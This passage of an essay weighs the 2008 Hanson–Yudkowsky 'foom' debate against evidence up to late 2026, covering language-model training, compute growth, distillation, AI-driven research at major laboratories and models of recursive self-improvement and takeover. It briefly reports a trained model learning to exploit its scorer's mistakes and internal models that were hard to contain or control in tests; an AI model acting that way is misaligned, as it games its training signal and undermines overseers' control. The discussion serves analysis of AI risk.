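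These cases support Hanson's view that human knowledge matters more as a task becomes messier. They give less support to his view that needing this knowledge slows a newcomer down, because the knowledge was easy to supply. DeepMind used a public collection of recordings, and OpenAI wrote its reward once and made only minor changes afterwards.

### What human text supplies

Language models depend on human knowledge far more than AlphaStar did. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of which people wrote. Usually the developer then trains it on human examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different responses and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward.

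Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, tested whether the human examples were necessary. They took a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion words and word fragments, and they went straight to reinforcement learning. Their new model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each problem. A simple program gave each answer a score r, mostly for being correct, and training made that answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

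A = (r − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

An answer therefore had to do better than the model's other attempts at the same problem. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average competitor's score. It began to write longer answers, check its own work and try other approaches, though nobody had given it examples of doing so.

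Human examples even lowered performance at first. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the team made a second model that began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. An early version scored only 59.0% on the AIME, which the team attributed to the small number of examples, but more training raised the score to 79.8%. The finished model was also much better than R1-Zero at following instructions and handling general requests.

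R1-Zero resembles AlphaGo Zero, but it had already been trained on a large part of what people have written. This mattered because, under the formula, 16 wrong answers all get the same score, and the model learns nothing about which was better. On a problem that the model solves 15.6% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 is about 93%. If its chance of success were one in a million, it would find a correct answer in only about one in 60,000 groups of 16. A model trained on no text would do far worse. Go doesn't have this problem, because every game has a winner, so even two random players produce something to learn from.

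Guo and colleagues give a similar explanation. Their starting model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning could select. They also found that reinforcement learning was limited on tasks such as essay writing, which no simple program can score. When another model does the scoring, the model being trained may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, so for these tasks they went back to human-made examples and kept reinforcement learning short.

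Language models come close to the evidence Hanson's reader had asked for. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, thought much the same argument applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models, where a very simple design with a lot of computing power beat many specialised programs. This counts against Hanson's expectation that a broad system needs a complicated combination of tools. Hanson could answer that the complexity is still there, in the billions of numbers the model learned from human text. At Jane Street he had said that if a mind's power comes from a million little pieces, he would call them content, whatever Yudkowsky called them. But a single learning method produced all those pieces, which is what Yudkowsky meant by a master trick.

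### A proof that nobody had written

Mathematics now provides a clear case in which a language model was not limited to repeating or recombining what people had written. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

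Claude could not have copied this proof, because no text contained it. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, Claude had learned from human text, and a mathematician helped choose the approach. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This is closer to what Yudkowsky described in 2011, when he expected an AI to absorb what people know and then go beyond it, than to his 2017 remark that our accumulated skills are worthless.

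Yudkowsky can fairly say that the need for human content has been a much weaker barrier than Hanson expected. People took thousands of years to produce that content, but a developer can train a model on a large part of it in a tiny fraction of the time. Hanson can still fairly reply that no broadly capable system has yet done without it. The self-taught programs have all been specialists, and nobody has tested an AI equivalent of his people in the forest, which would be a general AI with a superior design and no access to human knowledge.

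He also has a reasonable argument about unwritten knowledge. At Jane Street he said that employees are useful largely because they have learned a particular job from practice and from the people around them. Much of that knowledge is not on the internet, and no program can check it as quickly as Lean checks a proof. An AI that has to learn it by doing the work will learn at the speed of the work, though many copies could learn at once and share the results.

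None of this gives one project an obvious lead over the others. Every laboratory can use public text, and DeepSeek published both its method and its models. So if an AI can quickly absorb human knowledge, that supports Yudkowsky on speed more than on locality, unless one developer has a much better training method or far more computing power.

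## Large language models, compute and shared methods

Computing power played little part in Yudkowsky's picture of a brain in a box in a basement, because he thought a basement could already hold enough. On 2 December 2008, in a comment about Moravec's forecast, he guessed that someone who knew how could build a mind roughly as formidable as a human one on an ordinary 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even on one from 1996. He thought evolution had designed the brain rather badly, and that neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second, are too slow for efficient methods. He called his guess a "very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it".

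In July 2011, Hanson wrote that most successes in AI come "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architecture deserved little credit for recent successes. He expected future superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources".

### Training a mind and running one

Developers measure training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run with a known figure, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Transformer, a news site about AI, estimated that a standard laptop would need 30 million years to perform 10²⁷ operations. At that rate, the laptop would need about 15 million years to train Grok 4, and a desktop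 from 2008 would need much longer.

Cheaper hardware explains only part of this growth. Growth of fivefold a year for five years is a 3,125-fold increase, while Moore's law gives about a sixfold increase over the same time. Most of the growth came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Hanson was right that old methods would succeed on bigger machines, but he did not foresee how much people would pay for those machines.

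Yudkowsky's guess, however, was about running a mind, which takes far less computing than training one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models of at most a year earlier. Some useful models would even fit in the memory of a good desktop from 2008, which had about four gigabytes. DeepSeek, for example, trained small models from another Chinese developer on answers from R1, its reasoning model. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned, and takes up 1.5 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

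Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that this small model solves 84% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, but only 34% of those in GPQA, a set of hard four-choice science questions where guessing gets 25%. So a 2008 desktop could have slowly run a model that was decent at school mathematics problems, but nothing close to a human mind.

Yudkowsky may still be right that a desktop could run a human-level mind, since nobody has proved otherwise. But the basement team he imagined would have had to create that mind as well as run it. Developers found those 1.5 billion numbers by first training much larger models on huge amounts of text.

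### How much came from better ideas

Two recent studies try to separate the effect of scale from the effect of better methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and split each model's score *y* into four parts:

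ln(y / (1 − y)) = compute + release period + developer + everything else

Ten times as much compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of a model's score. All else equal, that would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model in the early part of the sample and 88% for the best model in the late part. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between those two models. Improvements that spread through the whole field reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of only 7.5.

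This is weaker evidence for the importance of hardware than it appears. Almost all of these models use the same basic design, the transformer, so the comparison cannot show how much the transformer itself contributed. If a design helps more on bigger machines, the equation counts that extra benefit as an effect of compute.

An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together raised it by less than a factor of ten.

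They then compared the transformer with its main predecessor, the LSTM. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer lets each word draw directly on all the earlier ones. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The trend among notable models stood at about 10²² operations in 2023, although the very largest runs used more. Extending the two curves to that scale gives a factor of about 350.

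The extrapolation is long, because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the result a good deal. If it is roughly right, it counts against both forecasts. Hanson's view that architecture deserves little credit is inconsistent with a design that cuts the compute needed 350-fold. Yudkowsky needed good ideas to make up for a lack of computing, but the best idea of the period helped most where computing was plentiful. On small machines, the ideas of the whole decade may have cut the compute needed only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives in ten years.

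### Whether AIs can trade what they learn

Better methods give one project a lasting lead only if others cannot copy them. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", published on 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that copying would be hard. He said that all developers of chess programs and data-mining tools had their programs learn from raw examples instead of buying ready-made knowledge to plug in. If two AIs each form their own concept of an apple on first seeing one, he wrote, their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language", even if they run the same code. He argued that different architectures make translation harder, and that cheap computing makes it easier to repeat the learning than to translate it.

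He also expected improvements to code to stay where they were made, because a change that suits one program doesn't fit another. The exception was AIs that had the same design and were built to share. He also thought that a major insight, such as a new general algorithm, might be worth selling.

Three days later, in "Shared AI Wins", Hanson replied that almost every technology starts in a wide variety of styles and then converges. People once built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Once people learn what works, they settle on standards, and anyone who sticks with an odd design falls behind. He thought the designs at AI conferences were incompatible because visionaries always work that way, and he expected commercial developers to try much harder to match each other.

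AI designs did converge. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and developers now use it for text, images and speech, so an improvement made for one of these often helps with the others. This convergence fits Hanson's forecast well, but it fits Yudkowsky's only if the transformer counts as one of the rare insights worth selling, though Google published it for anyone to use.

Methods also spread when their developers don't publish them. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Researchers gossip, change employers and work out rivals' methods from public hints. At Jane Street, Hanson had said that Silicon Valley firms accept leaks because they gain from other firms'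 leaks. Yudkowsky had joked that his institute would keep its best insights private and hope that everyone else published theirs.

Developers can copy skills as well as methods. In what is loosely called distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion words and word fragments are enough to pass on R1's style of reasoning. R1's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion, about 3,700 times as many, although the weaker model must already have had general training of its own. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers.

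Distillation has limits. Of the models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, while the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the tests that their developers had in mind, and developers still need reinforcement learning to build skills across many settings. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed to get close to the leaders severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

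This avoids Yudkowsky's obstacle without removing it. The two networks don't exchange their internal concepts. The weaker one forms its own from the stronger one's answers, which are in human language that both have already learned. Yudkowsky was probably right that this is a substitute for direct transfer, but it takes so much less work than learning everything from the start that it still spreads abilities.

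Networks can share their contents directly if they are close relatives. A developer copies a trained network, trains one copy further on computer code and another on medical texts, and then averages each pair of corresponding parameters:

merged parameter = (parameter in copy A + parameter in copy B) / 2

The merged network often keeps much of both skills. The method works because every parameter had the same role in both copies at the start, and the extra training changed each one only slightly. Two networks trained from different starting points don't match in this way. Suppose that in one network, unit 1 responds to cats and unit 2 to dogs, while in the other it is the reverse. Averaging them produces two units that each respond half to cats and half to dogs, so the merged network can't tell cats from dogs. Merging copies of one network is close to the exception that Yudkowsky made for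 AIs of a single design, but an identical design isn't enough without a common starting point.

Engineers can also join unrelated networks by training a connector between them, for example so that a language model can use what an image network has detected. But the largest developers train their main models mostly from data and do not import a rival's network, much as Yudkowsky expected. He described the technical barrier to sharing networks fairly well, but Hanson was more accurate about competition, because rivals can use published designs and ordinary text to stay close even without each other's networks.

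### Ten insights or thousands

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky guessed that AI still lacked about ten insights the size of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He based the guess on a comparison of what researchers understood about the mind with what they did not. He was sure the number was not one or a thousand, and he doubted it was a hundred. In December 2008, Hanson had calculated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would together make it about a million times as effective, which he thought was "nowhere near enough" for one project to overtake the world.

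Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale: the move from the LSTM to the transformer, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text, which saved a factor of 3.7. That concentration seems to favour a few big ideas, but the whole gain is fewer than twelve of Hanson's doublings and took the entire field eleven years. Raw compute grew about ten-million-fold in a decade, or 23 doublings.

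Training efficiency also leaves out most of what turns a trained network into a useful product, such as teaching it to follow instructions. Gundlach and colleagues did not run their own tests of better data. Mertens and colleagues found that even among models from one developer, after allowing for date and compute, the inefficient ones needed about 41 times as much compute as the efficient ones to reach the same score. They could not identify the causes, but experiments, specialisation and fine-tuning choices are likely ones, and Hanson's thousands of small insights may well be among them.

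The earlier rule for dividing compute was wrong because it was based partly on models too small to show the true pattern. As a result, it recommended too little text for large models. The transformer's advantage would likewise have looked modest in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some ideas might make small models worse and large ones better. A brilliant team in a basement could reject such an idea after testing it only on small models.

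These also differed from the kind of insights Yudkowsky had in mind. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", posted on 7 December 2008, he listed five plans for building an AI without understanding intelligence. The first was to raise enough venture capital for a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the most advanced neural networks on it. He compared this way of thinking to hitting the problem "with a really big rock". He granted that copying a brain or simulating evolution would eventually work with enough resources, but did not say the same of neural networks.

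Developers have since done something much like the first plan, and they still cannot explain in detail how their models produce answers. When Hanson asked how often powerful insights occur, Yudkowsky replied that whether such insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in reasonable time. A compact theory of intelligence may still exist, but developers have made much progress without finding it.

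### One system for many jobs

Yudkowsky has a better claim to have been right about generality. He has since said that reality went further in his direction than he had argued against Hanson, because systems with very simple architectures generalised widely and improved quickly with more compute.

His posts from 2008 support part of this. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky argued that it would be hard to build an AI that did biology research like a person but could learn nothing else, because any single human skill depends on many background abilities working together. He compared such an AI to a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He therefore ruled out a world in which specialised AIs match human abilities only as a group.

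He was predicting that AI would be broad, but not that its design would be simple. At Jane Street he said that human intelligence looked like "a bunch of major systems doing particular tasks" that cooperate, and he thought little of neural networks. Someone who had read only his side of the debate would have expected a general AI but been surprised that it came from one plain network trained to predict text. He more or less concedes this when he says reality went further than he had argued.

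Hanson did worse. In "Shared AI Wins", he wrote that creating human-level intelligence "by just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". At Jane Street he said that a human head contains millions of algorithms, and he seemed to expect computers to acquire them slowly, one kind after another. But he had also insisted that good structure needs a lot of good content. When Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data, Hanson answered that babies have inborn expectations and parents who direct their attention. He said an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", which language models did by learning from human text.

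The models' generality is also uneven. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index of ability, on tasks from its staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. Developers can also train for particular skills. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on hard mathematics problems, the difference in efficiency between models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, probably because some developers had trained for mathematics. One design can learn many jobs, as Yudkowsky expected, but people still do specific work to make it good at each one, as Hanson expected.

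Yudkowsky has admitted that the success of simple designs is partly awkward for him, because if more compute alone can carry a system to human level and somewhat beyond, the system can get there without self-improvement. In 2008 he had considered a similar path, in which programmers with only partial insight would develop a mind that could not improve itself and that either already used huge amounts of hardware or would gain little from more. He thought this less likely than his other scenarios and said it would count against him to some degree if it happened. This scenario describes the language models of the early 2020s quite well.

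### How close the followers are

Near the end of the 2008 debate, Hanson imagined a large community of AI developers with real customers, common standards and shared content. He wrote that the whole industry might then grow very fast, but that it would be hard to see how one project could get vastly ahead. The industry of late 2026 looks much like this, except that the leading group is small. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the five largest frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Having the most chips doesn't guarantee the best model, so fewer than five may be right at the frontier.

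No leading AI developer is close to having a monopoly on computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. These shares are far too small for one developer to do most of the world's AI work, but much larger than the tiny fraction Hanson had in mind when he asked how a single project could beat everyone else.

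Behind the leaders come many developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A good number of these developers are Chinese. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its general index since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average and between four and fourteen months behind at different times. For open-weight models, Epoch AI has published these comparisons:

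| Published | Measure | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

The autumn 2026 figures come from single fields, so they do not show that the gap has doubled. On the general index, the gap grew from about seven points to eight, which could be a slow widening or just chance. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis argues that the gap moves in cycles, in which one laboratory makes an advance, then the others work out what it did and catch up. An average over a few months depends a good deal on which part of the cycle it covers.

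A lag in months can also mislead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, when the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index. A closed model had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. The lag measures how long ago a closed model reached 51 and does not predict how long an open model will take to reach 60. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 adds that a model can catch up in coding and stay behind in other skills, and thinks the Chinese model Kimi K3 has made the American lead less clear. All of these comparisons leave out the stronger models that laboratories have not released.

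The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in ability. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Copying and distillation presumably explain much of why the followers are only months behind. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought that the compute gap had probably not changed much over time and that the gap in ability was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. The head of Zhipu AI has said that the gap in ability may be widening.

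A lead of a few months is modest for now. When training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of only 1.7 in four months. This is strong evidence for Hanson's view of how AI would develop up to this point.

In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky considered a world in which AIs trade all their improvements, and concluded that humans would still be in danger. He reasoned that nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain, so people would be like a country "that no one can invest in". Hanson answered a similar point by arguing that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by destroying the humans who live under them.

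### When AI does most of the research

All this evidence comes from a time when people still directed most AI research. Yudkowsky never expected a foom in such a period, since he thought people would have to improve an early AI themselves. A close race between laboratories run by people is therefore weak evidence that a race between laboratories run by AIs would also be close.

The same lead in time could produce a much larger gap in capability. Suppose that AI researchers make progress ten times faster once they reach a certain level, and that one laboratory gets there four months before its nearest rival. By the time the rival reaches that level, the leader has made forty months of progress at today's pace. Both then improve at the same speed and the lead is still four months, but their systems are much further apart.

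Copying might also get harder. A laboratory can distil a rival's model only if it can get answers from that model, and the leader could keep its best model for its own research. Even a follower that knew exactly what the leader had done would need about three months for a new training run. The laboratory with the most chips can also run the most AI systems as researchers. Epoch AI described the help from AI in April 2026 as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. It expected that to change within a few years, and thought the leaders could then extend their lead even if their advantage in computing stayed the same.

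But research also needs experiments, which already take up most of the compute spending at AI laboratories. If the most valuable ideas prove useful only in large training runs, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person will spend much of its time waiting for chips. That would slow down the leader and give rivals time to react. However, Gundlach and colleagues measured only ideas that human researchers happened to find. A much better researcher might find ideas that work well on small machines, as Yudkowsky assumed when he guessed that a desktop would be enough.

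## AI systems doing AI research at the leading laboratories

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were doing a good deal of the work at the laboratories that build them. This is the closest example so far of what Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, when an AI that helped to make a better AI was still hypothetical. People can now count the tasks these systems finish and measure how much faster the models improve.

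People still disagree about whether to call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and adds, "We are not there yet". METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in a July note that some people use the term whenever a model's abilities help produce better models, while others use it only when this feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Under the broader definition, recursive self-improvement has begun, though people still do much of the work.

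### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR made the most thorough investigation. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

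The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or it may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do.

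Much of the acceleration is also invisible from outside the laboratories. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the released models alone could fit an unchanged trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but the unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain.

For the foom debate, it matters whether AI caused the speed-up. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic credited human researchers with the gains it could identify in Mythos.

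Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and one team member had declined a job offer from the company. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising the redactions. These limits are not a reason to reject the estimate, but the public version supports the claim that progress is faster than before much better than the claim that AI is the cause.

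Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research plausibly explains the difference. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

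On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. It made the announcement to prospective shareholders in an amended securities filing. Yudkowsky had said in 2008 that he would distrust founders who expected to take over the world but talked about return on investment.

### Half the tasks at OpenAI, and a straight line at Google

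OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how much research its agents can finish alone. Of the assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only a quarter of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The researchers who used the agents most ran up bills of $23,000 a day.

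Suppose these tasks were a researcher's whole job, and the agents, with their 46% success rate, finished their share instantly and perfectly. The researcher would still have to do the other 54%, and would work about 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54). In practice, people also have to describe each task and check the result, and much of their work takes longer than four hours or never reaches an agent. But they can also use agents for jobs they would not have attempted before, which the calculation leaves out.

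Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to an October 2026 article in Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which it attributed to more compute and to investment in its organisation. Yet in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

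The two statements from Google DeepMind may be compatible. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas, so AI could be helping a great deal while progress continues at its old pace. AI's help may also have grown quickly that autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant self-improvement in a broader sense. At the least, the October report shows that a laboratory can have AI write most of its code without progress visibly speeding up.

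### Models that stay inside

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

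Hanson had argued that secrecy is expensive because a project that hides its advances gives up the income from selling them. A laboratory that keeps its best model internal loses only part of that income, since it can go on selling older models while the best one, which outsiders cannot distill, works on the successor. This makes a local takeoff easier than if developers had to release each advance to profit from it. But at least two companies are in this position, and a third has comparable resources, so no project is yet alone.

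It also makes foom harder to notice. Someone who follows only public releases could see steady progress for months while the gap inside the laboratories widened.

### What happens above and below one

Economists have now written down the kind of model that Yudkowsky asked for in 2013, in which the outcome depends on the returns to research. A simple version is

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, measured by how little computing it needs to reach a given level of ability, and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given time, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The return to research is r = λ/β. If effort keeps growing, each doubling of effort eventually leads to r doublings of efficiency.

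Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles whenever A does. Software then improves at an increasing rate if r is above 1 and at a falling rate if r is below 1. With λ equal to 1 and a first doubling that takes four months, the results are:

| Return r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings |
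|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 months | 16 months | 341 years |
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 5.7 months | 8.2 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 3.2 months | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 2 months | 1.1 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The threshold at 1 determines whether growth eventually explodes, but it is a poor guide to the next few years, since returns of 0.8 and 1.2 both give a thousandfold gain within a decade. This weakens Yudkowsky's expectation that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode. In the bottom row, which is closer to what he had in mind, doublings start out months apart and the tenth takes about five days.

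The table assumes that research consists only of thinking. In a 2025 paper, the research group Forethought examined two obstacles to an explosion driven by software alone: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments AI researchers can run at once, and training each new generation of AI systems could take months.

To add the first obstacle to the model, suppose that effort depends equally on the number of researchers, N, and the amount of experimentation, E, so that R = √(N × E). If E stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by only 41%, so an explosion requires a return above 2. Forethought considered it plausible that E would grow too, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If E doubles along with N, the threshold returns to 1.

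Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Many of the best ideas of the last decade proved their worth mainly in large models, which makes an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware less likely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. An attempt to measure how easily researchers could substitute for that compute was inconclusive.

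The second obstacle limits the speed of an explosion more than its likelihood. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, which has a threshold at 1, like k in Yudkowsky's atomic pile. The number compares how much a gain in ability raises later research productivity with how much harder the next gain has become. Even above the threshold, each generation of AI can't be built until the previous one is finished. If the reproduction number is 2 and a successor takes three months to build, a small gain can at best double in effect every three months, no matter how many AI researchers the laboratory runs. To foom in weeks, an AI would have to improve itself without a full training run or make those runs much shorter.

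### An estimate of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate whether the real loop is above 1. They multiplied three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of software on ability

For the return to research they used 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. For the effect of software on ability they used 6.5, which means that making the software 10% more efficient adds about 0.6 points to the Epoch index. The loop therefore reaches 1 if each extra point on the index makes research about 15% more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. From what engineers reported, the actual gain had been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That gives

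1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

A loop of 0.6 cannot sustain an acceleration by itself, but it multiplies gains that come from outside. One unit of outside gain leads to a further 0.6, then 0.36 and so on, for a total of 2.5. If outside inputs such as staff kept growing as before, software progress would eventually run about two and a half times as fast as it would without the loop. A loop well below 1 could therefore produce roughly METR's doubling, so the doubling is not evidence that an explosion has started.

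It also does not rule out that a laboratory has passed the threshold. In Burtsev's model, a laboratory can pass it before anyone sees an unusual acceleration, and extra staff or chips can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate rough, and they found that the gain per point had been rising. Their figure for research effort may be out of date, because OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

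An acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that use the same amount of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step needed no computing at all, training would be only twice as efficient. OpenAI's success rates are high for monitoring training runs and low for some kinds of engineering, which suggests that AI speeds up some parts of the work far more than others. This is close to Hanson's view that there is no single place to improve intelligence. The limit would disappear if AI learned to do the other step as well, and the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months is a reason to expect that to happen to some extent.

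Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. A program can quickly check whether an algorithm runs faster, but not whether a negotiation or a business plan was good. If AI improved in this uneven way, a software explosion would speed up mathematics and coding, while the rest of the economy followed slowly. Foom would require broader ability as well, because it depends on an AI that can outdo everyone else in the world.

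### How fast would weeks be?

A doubling means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace. To make ten years of progress in a week, it would have to move about 520 times as fast as that old pace. Progress in 2026 is therefore far slower than a foom, although Yudkowsky had not expected a foom while people still did much of the research.

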